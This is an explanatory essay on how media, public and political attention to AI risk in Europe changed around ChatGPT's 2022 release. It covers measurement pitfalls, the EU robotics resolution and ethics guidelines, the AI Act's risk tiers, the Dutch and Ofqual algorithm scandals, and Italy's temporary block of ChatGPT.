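# Public and political attention to AI risk in Europe before and after the 2022 release of ChatGPT

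## What counts as attention to AI risk in Europe

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. Over the following year, Swedish newspapers carried more opinion pieces about artificial intelligence (AI), members of the European Parliament and the Swiss parliament spoke about it more often, and the EU negotiated the final form of a law on it, the AI Act. Much of the discussion was about danger. It is an open question how much of this ChatGPT caused, partly because people count different things as attention.

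### Attention, salience and framing

Media attention is how much news outlets concern themselves with a subject, public attention how much ordinary people do, and political attention how much parliaments and governments do. Poseliuzhna (2023), in *Towards the Politicization of Artificial Intelligence in the EU?*, uses similar indicators of AI's importance: the number of media articles, citizens' awareness of the technology, and what politicians say in speeches and online. Levels of attention can differ among the three groups. Poseliuzhna reports that many policy efforts on AI began as early as 2017 or 2018, yet the subject had little public resonance from 2017 to 2021. Someone who polled citizens in those years would therefore have found much less attention to AI than someone who read the European Commission's papers.

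Salience is how prominent a subject is compared with others, regardless of what people say about it. Framing is what people take the subject to be about, such as jobs, ethics, security or human extinction. The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman and is reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*: to frame something is to pick out certain sides of it and "make them more salient", so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Entman's "salient" refers to the parts of a story within one text, while the salience of an issue is its prominence among other issues. An article on facial recognition adds one to the count of AI articles whether it is about catching criminals or racial bias.

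In the European Parliament, the salience of AI rose after ChatGPT's release, but its framing mostly stayed the same. In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined parliamentary speeches from 2014 to 2024 and found that talk of AI increased steeply after the release, both there and in the three other legislatures they studied. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024. According to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the German internet research institute CAIS, they found that the underlying narratives, that AI was governable and needed coordinated regulation, hardly changed. The comparison is imprecise because the two teams read different material and a narrative is not quite the same as a frame. Still, a count of speeches alone would have suggested a much bigger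 change in views than Goldmann and Plümer found.

Agenda-setting is the process by which media, experts or politicians influence which subjects others think important. The classic study, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested a hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press was often unsuccessful in telling people what to think but "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". During the 1968 American presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then compared the answers with the emphasis in the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks that supplied most of the town's political news. The correlation between the issues emphasized in major news items and those voters named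 was 0.967.

A correlation between media coverage and public concern does not prove that coverage sets the public's agenda. In an election, editors may follow their readers, or both may follow the candidates. The same problem arises with AI, where coverage, public interest and political speech all rose within months of each other. Evidence from Sweden is mixed. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which Swedes came to regard heavily covered issues as more important over time, but also an older finding that Swedish voters followed the parties on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research later widened from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, which brings it close to framing. On that wider view, a campaign could change which danger of AI people think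 about without making them think about AI more.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a subject up the public or political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. His definition, as quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), includes a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland has argued that this is too broad. His narrower definition, published in 1997, requires an event that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm on a particular area or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

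ChatGPT easily fits Kingdon's version of a focusing event, as a symbol that caught on. It fits Birkland's less well because, although the launch was sudden and everyone could see it, it was not a disaster, and the harms it brought to mind did not fall on any one place or group. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on the agendas of the US Congress and the American media but still did not meet the classic definition, partly because it unfolded slowly and experts had expected something like it. Birkland also uses the term *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

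### Present harms and extinction risk

The term "AI risk" is used for both present harms and extinction risk. Present harms are risks from AI already in use, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, disinformation and job loss. Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. A count of attention to AI risk can be large or tiny depending on which meaning is used.

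The Swedish study shows how far the numbers can swing. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the debate and opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", in Swedish or English. After removing duplicates and misidentified pieces they had 318 articles. They read them all and judged that only 74 were really about AI. Coders then decided whether a risk formed part of each article's core argument, and if so whether it was a concrete problem of the here and now or a hypothetical or existential one. They also gave each article a topic label. Their figures support at least five answers to the question of how many pieces dealt with AI risk:

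| What counts | Articles |
|---|---|
| Any opinion piece that mentions AI | 318 |
| A piece about AI with a risk of any kind at its core | 42 |
| A piece with a concrete, short-term risk at its core | 31 |
| A piece with a hypothetical or existential risk at its core | 11 |
| A piece about AI with "risk" as its main topic | 9 |

Depending on what counts as risk, 57%, 15% or 12% of the articles about AI were about risk. Even the 11 articles coded as long-term may overstate interest in extinction, because that category also included hypothetical scenarios that fall short of it. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, so a single persistent author had a large effect on the count.

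### How researchers measure attention, and how the measures mislead

The simplest measure is a count of articles that contain a keyword, but this includes articles that mention AI only in passing, as more than three quarters of the hits in the Swedish figures did. One of them argued for combining military and civilian research and named AI in a list of useful fields. Automated collection adds other errors. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, gathered 15,539 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. They removed 4,827 as duplicates or near-duplicates and another 4,525 because "AI" appeared on the web page but not in the article. The final set had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI.

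The number of articles that describe AI-related danger can rise much faster than their share of all AI coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to tag sentences that describe situations of danger, such as a warning or a person at risk. The share of articles with at least one such sentence rose modestly, from 37.7% before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8% after it. But the total number of articles grew more than sixfold, so the number with such a sentence rose from roughly 300 to roughly 2,260. The share can also change because the mix of outlets changes. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before the launch, so that outlet has little effect on the earlier share and more on the later one.

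Danger words do not reliably show that a sentence presents AI as the threat. Two annotators read 200 of the tagged sentences from before ChatGPT's launch. One judged AI to be the source of the threat in 35% of them, and the other in 31%. In the rest, the risk was unclear, benefits balanced it, or AI was protecting people from it.

Search data come mostly from Google Trends, which gives researchers a quick weekly measure of public curiosity. It publishes only relative interest, scaled to each series' own peak, so a steep rise does not show how many people searched. The data also don't show why people searched. A pupil who wants help with an essay and a parent who fears for the pupil's future job may both type "ChatGPT".

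Surveys come closer to what people think, but much depends on whether the question mentions AI. Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI as a danger in answer to an open question that does not mention it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed awareness of the subject since December 2022, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". Its current series covers only American residents, in samples of 300. In a random sample of that size, a true figure of 10% could easily come out between 7% and 13%. The organisation calls the method rough and notes that some participants do not take the questions seriously.

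In British surveys, more people picked AI from a list than named it unprompted. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, put a similar open question to 1,452 adults in the summer of 2024 and estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI. In 2023, the pollster YouGov had let people pick up to three possible causes from a list, and about 17% picked AI or robots. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% naming it freely and 38% picking it from the list. This is probably in part because nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have averaged about two. That difference makes the higher figure for AI on the list more striking. Elsey and Moss tentatively suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or that they do think of it but fear looking silly.

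The answers to open questions also depend on the wording. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned Americans to different versions of a standard polling question. When asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment. When asked which problem would be the gravest for the whole world in the future if nobody acted on it, 25% did. A European poll about the country's biggest problem today could therefore find almost nobody worried about AI, even if many people expected trouble from it in twenty years. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that answers to open questions do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns, but two polls with different wordings cannot establish a trend.

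Researchers usually measure political attention by counting speeches or mentions in parliamentary transcripts. These counts depend partly on the parliamentary timetable. Once the AI Act was before the European Parliament, its members had to debate it, so mentions of AI would have risen somewhat even if no member had become more worried. Counts can also understate political attention, because governments can do a lot about AI while their parliaments say little. Poseliuzhna thought in 2023 that this was usually the case, with governments acknowledging the importance of AI but national parliaments not yet the main forum for the debate.

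### Which Europe

In this comparison, Europe means the EU's institutions, its member states, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The UK and Switzerland are outside the EU, but researchers have studied their publics, newspapers and parliaments, and have studied Britain's more than almost any others in Europe.

The evidence covers Europe very unevenly. Ryazanov and colleagues complain that the vast majority of earlier media studies looked only at American or British outlets, and the European exceptions they name are Austrian and German. Their own 18 sites include five from Britain and none from the rest of Europe. The study of opinion pages covers Sweden, and Bruinsma and colleagues recommend repeating it in Norway, Denmark and Spain. There is little research on southern and eastern Europe. Even Poseliuzhna, who works at a Polish university, wrote about the debate at EU level rather than the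 one in Poland. A result from London or Stockholm may hold in Athens or Bucharest, but there is little evidence to check it against. Studies of the European Parliament do not provide that evidence, since they describe one institution rather than individual countries.

### The AI Act's risk tiers

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. Its duties rise with the level of risk. The Act bans a few uses as unacceptable, including social scoring, which ranks people by their behaviour or status, and live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for the police. High-risk uses, such as software that helps to select job applicants or assists a court, are legal but must meet requirements on quality, transparency, safety and human oversight. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August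 2028 for others. For limited-risk systems, people must be told when they are dealing with a machine or looking at a deepfake. The Act places no duties on minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI, the Act's term for models that can serve many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. The strictest of these rules apply to models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. The four tiers sort particular uses of AI by their danger to health, safety and fundamental rights, so they mostly concern present harms.

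### Three accounts of the rise

According to one account, Europe was already attentive, since EU officials had worked on AI for years before November 2022 and the debate was under way when ChatGPT was released. According to a rival account, ChatGPT itself drew the attention by letting ordinary people, journalists and politicians try a capable AI system. According to the third, the main cause was expert warnings and campaigns, such as the March 2023 open letter in which AI researchers and company heads called for a six-month pause in the development of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

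## The view that Europe was attentive before ChatGPT

Those who hold that Europe was already attentive do not deny that people talked about AI more after November 2022. Their point is that the increase happened inside a debate that already had its institutions and its terms. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. Before ChatGPT's release, European institutions had expert bodies on AI, a shared vocabulary for its dangers, and a draft law that sorted uses of AI by risk.
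2. After the release, politicians, officials and campaigners went on using the same categories of danger.
3. If people discuss a danger more often but understand it in the same way, the volume of the debate has changed and its substance has not.

The conclusion is that ChatGPT increased the amount of debate about AI risk in Europe without changing its substance. Goldmann and Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives hardly changed, which supports the second premise, at least for that institution. The first premise depends on what Europeans wrote and did between 2016 and 2022.

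### The Parliament's robotics resolution

In May 2016, six and a half years before ChatGPT's release, Mady Delvaux, a centre-left member of the European Parliament (MEP) from Luxembourg, presented a draft resolution on robots. The European Parliament's *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) mostly concerned who should be liable when a robot that makes its own decisions causes damage. But in one recital, a clause of the preamble that gives reasons for what follows, Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If nobody prepared for this, she wrote, people might lose control of what they had made and perhaps the ability to ensure "the survival of the species".

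The warning did not get past the legal affairs committee. The version that the committee adopted in January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), replaces it with a single clause on the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The clause omits the original timescale, the loss of control and the survival of the species. The final resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), keeps the clause unchanged. MEPs passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to an official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

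MEPs replaced the warning about extinction with a milder and vaguer interest in the distant future. Delvaux had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their results. The committee asked instead for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" and for a public dialogue on the consequences of the technology. Its members also thought it essential to guarantee "that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Both passages stayed in the final text.

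Jobs seem to have caused more argument. CNN (2016) quoted Delvaux's line about survival but led its story with the idea that robots should pay taxes. The committee's report still raised the possibility of taxing robots' work to help pay for retraining the unemployed. The final resolution omits that recital, and EU Reporter (2017) quoted Delvaux as disappointed that a right-wing coalition had refused to take account of possible harm to the job market.

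*AI* (2017), a press statement from the centre-right EPP Group, describes the European Parliament as the first parliament to debate robotics and AI. Whether or not that is true, Parliament's resolution is good evidence that some European legislators paid attention early. However, it was only a request to the Commission, and it was more about robots than about AI in general. The definition of a smart robot that MEPs proposed required "at least a minor physical support", meaning a body of some kind, so ChatGPT would not have counted.

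### The ethics guidelines

The Commission's work had a wider scope. In June 2018 it set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. In its draft guidelines of December 2018, the group discussed five critical concerns: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for humans, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns".

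Three of these have clear successors in the AI Act's rules on facial recognition, disclosure and social scoring. Weapons have none because the Act does not apply to military AI. This overlap is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that Europe had worked out its categories before ChatGPT.

The experts did not agree on the passage about longer-term concerns, and they noted above it that it had been "highly controversial". It gave three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that reach moral judgements of their own and act on them), and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. The experts described all this as speculative and perhaps very improbable, but the harm could in some cases be very high, so they recommended spending money on reducing the uncertainty. A footnote explained that if each generation of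 AGI could build a more powerful one, later generations might lose the values that the original designers had carefully put in. Many more people would hear this argument in 2023. The passage does not mention extinction.

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on AI at the Commission, describes its debates in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Long-term risks caused more discussion than any other point, and members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting. Most agreed that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disputed whether AGI and artificial moral agents were real risks. More than 500 people commented on the draft guidelines during a six-week public consultation, and they were similarly divided over AGI.

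The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, kept a few sentences on unspecified long-term concerns, with advice to reassess them regularly. The examples moved to a footnote, along with the remark that many people thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta wrote in *No red lines* that the section had disappeared completely, a slight overstatement. They also reported that it shrank after two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in.

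Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who had worked on the passage, publicly attacked the result. In an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reprints in part, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks, though he also thought them the best in the world on the subject. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared his disappointment. The two had worked together on text for the guidelines, but none of it appeared in the final version.

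Metzinger's wider charge was "ethics washing", meaning that companies keep an ethical debate going to put off regulation. Klöver and Fanta's findings give this some support. Among the 52 members, they counted 26 industry representatives, including people from lobbying associations, and only four ethics experts. Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had the job of listing "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They proposed several, including citizen scoring and research on autonomous weapons. Industry members then successfully pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed.

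Lobbying does not explain what happened to AGI, however. Dignum and Floridi were academics, and Smuha notes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, people often did not divide by stakeholder group. Many well-informed Europeans in 2019 thought AGI was science fiction. Not everyone who worried about the long term worried mainly about human extinction. *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (Metzinger, 2018), a paper in a European Parliament publication, warns, among other dangers, that engineers might create conscious machines, which could suffer and which have no political representation.

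### From guidelines to a draft law

Smuha rejects the idea that the guidelines were a substitute for law. In June 2019 the same experts published policy recommendations asking the EU to explore binding rules for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. They suggested mandatory traceability, audits and checks before use. Soon afterwards Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, said she would propose legislation in her first 100 days.

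In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document that outlined binding requirements for high-risk uses. Two months later Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the expert group, reviewed it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts and that the ethical dimension was almost absent. The legislative proposal followed in April 2021 with the tiers of risk that the Act still has. Governments began to draft amendments on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release.

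The political scientist Regine Paul offers a commercial explanation for why the EU organised its AI law around risk, so the law's structure may not be proof that its makers were worried. She analysed the policy documents and interviewed experts from the Commission and the expert group. According to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*, she concluded that sorting AI by risk was part of an attempt to create a European market for AI that was more competitive against the United States and China. On this view, the risk tiers serve a commercial purpose by limiting heavy regulation to a small area and leaving companies fairly free elsewhere.

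The earlier documents fit Paul's explanation quite well. In the 2017 resolution, MEPs worried that Europe might have to follow standards set by other countries, and they warned several times against stifling innovation. The first of the three aims in the Commission's April 2018 AI strategy was more investment. Metzinger made a similar point more harshly when he described the talk of "trustworthy AI" as a way to develop future markets. The word "risk" in an EU document is therefore weak evidence of alarm, although the concern about discrimination or surveillance may well have been sincere, since an official can want both a bigger market and fairer algorithms.

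The fullest record of what MEPs thought comes from the Parliament's special committee on AI, chaired by Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Parliament set it up in June 2020, and by March 2022 it had held 30 hearings and ten workshops. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) studied the transcripts of two hearings from autumn 2021, one on AI and bias and the other on AI and data, in which 24 MEPs questioned academics, campaigners and industry representatives. Bias and regulation dominated the discussion. But Chiappetta chose these hearings because they bore on discrimination, so they cannot show that discrimination dominated the committee's work as a whole. She mentions that MEPs did not at first treat bias as a central topic and added a separate hearing on it partly because experts had raised it.

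The MEPs agreed that AI could discriminate and that poor people and ethnic minorities were the most exposed, but they disagreed about the implications. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked whether some decisions should be left to people. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, wondered whether a decision could count as discriminatory if the AI had used objective, well-structured data. Adriana Maldonado López, a Spanish social democrat, was confident that AI systems could correct their own biases.

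Chiappetta concludes that MEPs had a limited grasp of AI and that some believed it was sentient. The claim about sentience seems too strong. Her main example is a question from the French MEP Gilles Lebreton, who asked whether AI could now create its own selection criteria and so produce biases of artificial origin. Machine-learning systems do find their own criteria in data, and a person can ask about that without believing the systems are sentient. A more basic problem, which she acknowledges, is that party lines shape what MEPs ask, so their questions are an uncertain guide to what they believe.

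The UK government paid slightly more attention to long-term AI risk than the EU did, at least on paper. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning a general AI whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. This was a passing remark in a strategy mostly about investment, skills and economic growth, but the AI Act proposal, published five months earlier, contained no equivalent.

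### Two scandals about algorithms

Most people had no reason to read any of these documents. Two scandals brought the harms of automated decisions to a much larger audience.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments, which ruined many families. Its officials had used a self-learning model to decide which claims to check, and the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Much of the harm came from a harsh law and from officials who applied it without mercy, and parents would have suffered from both even if people had picked every claim by hand.

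The British case was over much faster. The pandemic had forced schools to cancel exams in the summer of 2020, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted, partly using each school's past results. The formula lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places. Pupils protested in the streets against "the algorithm", and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

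Politicians drew on cases like these. Chiappetta reports that at the November 2021 hearing on bias, the Spanish MEP Pernando Barrena Arza asked how public services could keep their algorithms from penalising the most vulnerable. He cited Austria, where software scored people by their job prospects, and the Netherlands, where algorithms had singled out people in poorer neighbourhoods as likely benefit cheats. The Dutch example could be the childcare affair, but it sounds at least as much like SyRI, a separate fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped in February 2020.

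The scandals show real public attention to present harms, and they are the strongest reply to the charge that only specialists cared before ChatGPT. But many of the people involved would not have said that they were angry about AI. Ofqual's formula was a statistical adjustment without machine learning, and most people who followed the Dutch affair saw it as a matter of benefits and the abuse of state power. Counts of articles containing "artificial intelligence" will miss much of the coverage of both, so they probably understate earlier European concern about automated decisions. Because many people did not see the scandals as being about AI, it is also doubtful that this concern would have grown into the debate of 2023 without something else to make the connection.

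### The news before ChatGPT

News coverage of AI had been growing for years before ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that its clearest result was a rise in coverage beginning around 2014 to 2016, in some studies by orders of magnitude. Brantner and Saurwein's Austrian study covered 1991 to 2018, and about 40% of all the mentions of AI it found came from articles published in the final year.

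Most of the studies also found that the coverage was mostly positive, including the Austrian study and Köstler and Ossewaarde's German one. Journalists tended to write favourably about AI in business, healthcare and education. The dangers they wrote about included bias, lost jobs, loss of control, war and the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding. Two studies found that the tone grew slightly more negative over time. An Austrian or German reader in 2018 would therefore have read about AI much more often than five years earlier, but usually as a promising technology. During the same months, members of the Commission's expert group were arguing over lists of AI's dangers.

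Nguyen and Hekman examined 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years and found that reporting declined after 2018, which they suggest was the peak of a cycle of hype. Ryazanov and colleagues describe attention just before ChatGPT as already historically high. Both can be true, since coverage may fall from a peak and still be far above its 2013 level. But there is little sign that coverage rose in 2022 before ChatGPT's release, as it should have if European attention had been building steadily towards its 2023 level.

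These studies are weak evidence about Europe. In six of the most comprehensive ones, *The New York Times* supplied most of the data, so "the English-language press" often means the American press. The German study is one of a group of close readings that each used at most 136 articles. Coverage in the English-language press also depended on few people. In Brennen and colleagues' research on American and British news, the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman studied.

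### How far the attention reached

Smuha wrote in 2019 that AI ethics had become "virtually mainstreamed", but she offered no data on public opinion. She documented a debate among 52 experts, a few hundred commenters and officials from national governments. Poseliuzhna's judgement that the subject had little public resonance before 2022 seems more accurate. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, had already asked Europeans about robots and AI, but their answers do not show that they were thinking about the subject before they were asked.

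Extinction risk was marginal even among the specialists. Delvaux's warning about the survival of the species was dropped in committee, the expert group moved AGI to a footnote, and the British government gave it a sentence. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no tier for extinction risk. People who took the danger seriously reached European institutions more than once before the open letters of 2023, so people in Brussels had heard of the idea and had mostly decided to leave it out.

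The substance of a debate depends on how much weight people give to each danger, as well as on which dangers they list. If a danger moves from a footnote to the front pages, the debate has changed, even if that danger was already on the list. The third premise of the argument for continuity leaves out this weight. It holds that nothing of substance changed if discrimination, surveillance and loss of control were all on the list in both 2018 and 2023.

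In 2019 the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch published the English translation of Klöver and Fanta's article, in which one of the complaints was that long-term risks had nearly disappeared from the guidelines. In 2025 Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch complained that "superintelligence" and AGI were getting too much attention while highly capable models that already existed urgently needed governance, though they added that they also took long-term risks seriously. The two sides of the dispute are recognisably the same as in the expert group, which is a small point in favour of continuity. But the 2025 complaint would not have applied to the 2019 guidelines, which mentioned AGI only in a footnote.

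The argument is strongest for the EU institutions' attention to present harms. Officials and MEPs had named most of these harms by 2019 and put several into a draft law by 2021. The argument is much weaker as an explanation of why attention rose when it did. The guidelines, the White Paper and the draft law had all been published by October 2022, when far fewer people were talking about AI than after ChatGPT's release.

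## The view that ChatGPT caused the rise

Before November 2022, most people who wanted to know about the dangers of AI had to rely on experts. Those who credit ChatGPT with the rise in attention argue that this reliance had limited public interest. In their view, a free chatbot let people try a capable system and form their own opinions, which no report or draft law could do. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. It describes AI as abstract and opaque to much of the public, and debates about it as usually remote from daily life.

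Rauchfleisch and colleagues also call the launch a carefully staged media event. That seems doubtful, because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "research preview" and some of its staff later said the reaction surprised them. But the launch could have caused the rise in attention without being staged, as long as people wanted to try the product.

On this view, people use ChatGPT, find it impressive or unsettling, and want to read about it, so editors commission more stories, including some about what goes wrong. The stories raise questions for regulators, such as what happens to users' data and whether children should have access. Officials then act or have to explain why they aren't acting. There is good evidence that people used ChatGPT, and Italian documents connect the news to official action. The evidence that readers' interest influenced editors' decisions is mostly timing.

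### Why a chatbot and not an image generator

People could already try other kinds of generative AI in July 2022, when DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which make pictures from typed descriptions, entered beta testing. Ryazanov and colleagues think it plausible that coverage of AI images was already growing before ChatGPT. If access to a striking AI product were enough to start a general debate, one should have started that summer.

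Rauchfleisch and colleagues offer three reasons why AI image generators didn't cause a similar rise in attention. More jobs involve writing than drawing, people find AI text harder to tell from human work than AI images, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave ChatGPT extra publicity. The first reason is the most convincing. The publicity from Microsoft may explain why interest lasted, but it can't explain the interest in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, because Microsoft announced its new investment only in January 2023.

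Staff at the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, put more weight on access. *ChatGPT in the Public Sector* (2023), by the Council's Analysis and Research Team, points out that most advanced language models were available only to paying customers. Large companies hesitated to offer theirs free because offensive or false answers could damage their reputations. The paper also notes that AI had supported Google searches in English since 2019. Many Europeans had therefore used a language model for years without noticing, and evidently people had to know they were using AI before they would talk about it.

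Free access alone did not draw lasting attention either. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a free chatbot called BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, but only in the United States, and it made little lasting impression. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine had made news worldwide with his belief that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, but readers could not try it. ChatGPT was free, open to most of the world and good enough to be useful, though one launch is not enough to tell which of these mattered most.

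### How quickly people took it up

ChatGPT had a million users within days of its release. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and the Council's research team cite more than 40 million visits a day by late February. These numbers are worldwide, and one person can make several visits. There is much less early evidence for Europe. In a Deloitte survey of British adults in mid-2023, about a quarter had used a generative AI tool of any kind. That is many millions of people, but half a year after the launch most Britons still knew about the technology only from others.

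Google Trends data show that interest in AI surged immediately after ChatGPT's launch, to levels "several orders of magnitude" above those of the year before, according to Ryazanov and colleagues. The size of the increase is probably overstated, since Google's hundred-point scale can hardly show more than a hundredfold rise, but the timing is clear. Searches for rival chatbots began to rise in the week of 5 February 2023, when Google announced Bard, according to *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). Neither study gives separate figures for European countries.

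Twitter data give some idea of the differences between countries. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users, from the launch to 1 February 2023. Users in Sweden, Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK were among the earliest to join the discussion. About 20% of all the users had joined within 12 days, which is close to a steady rate, since 12 days is about a fifth of the period. Tweeting fell in mid-December and picked up again in January, after news of Microsoft's investment and of a paid version of ChatGPT. New people were still joining two months after the launch, which is unusual for a novelty.

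Over those two months, 51% of the tweets were neutral about ChatGPT and 31% were positive, but people who joined the discussion later were less positive on average. Programmers tended to join early, while people in jobs that depend on writing joined later and were less enthusiastic. On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and art directors replied angrily about ethics, artistic integrity and the value of creative work. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the debate became more negative because sceptics joined it, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

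The timing matters for the dispute over causes because the sceptics arrived before the expert warnings of March 2023. But the evidence covers only Twitter users, who are more interested in technology than most people, and 68% of the tweets were in English. The researchers also used an OpenAI model to classify the tweets, although it agreed with human coders 87% of the time.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

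Official reactions began about two months after the launch. In early February 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said that ChatGPT showed both the opportunities and the risks of AI, and used it to argue for solid rules. In the same week Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. Replika had existed since 2017, so the timing fits the idea that ChatGPT had made officials look at chatbots in general, though one order is weak evidence.

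The Garante turned to ChatGPT in March, after a software fault on 20 March showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that the fault could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), traces the inquiry to press reports of this fault. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) mentions both the leak and "vast media coverage" of ChatGPT over the previous months. For Italy, then, there is direct evidence that news coverage led to official action, but no sign that complaints from users did.

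On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, used an urgent procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy for the time being. He gave four main grounds under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law:

- OpenAI had not told people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
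- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

OpenAI responded by cutting off access from Italy. Its executives met the Garante by video on 5 April, and six days later Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them, including a clear privacy notice, a way to object to having one's data used for training, and a request for users' ages. It announced its changes and restored access on 28 April. People who found false information about themselves could send OpenAI a request, but the company was still researching how to correct such errors.

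The last condition was a public information campaign, with content that OpenAI had to agree with the Garante in advance. OpenAI instead arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, and bought space in two newspapers. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not consulted it. It fined the company €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026, almost entirely on one procedural point (PPC Land, 2026).

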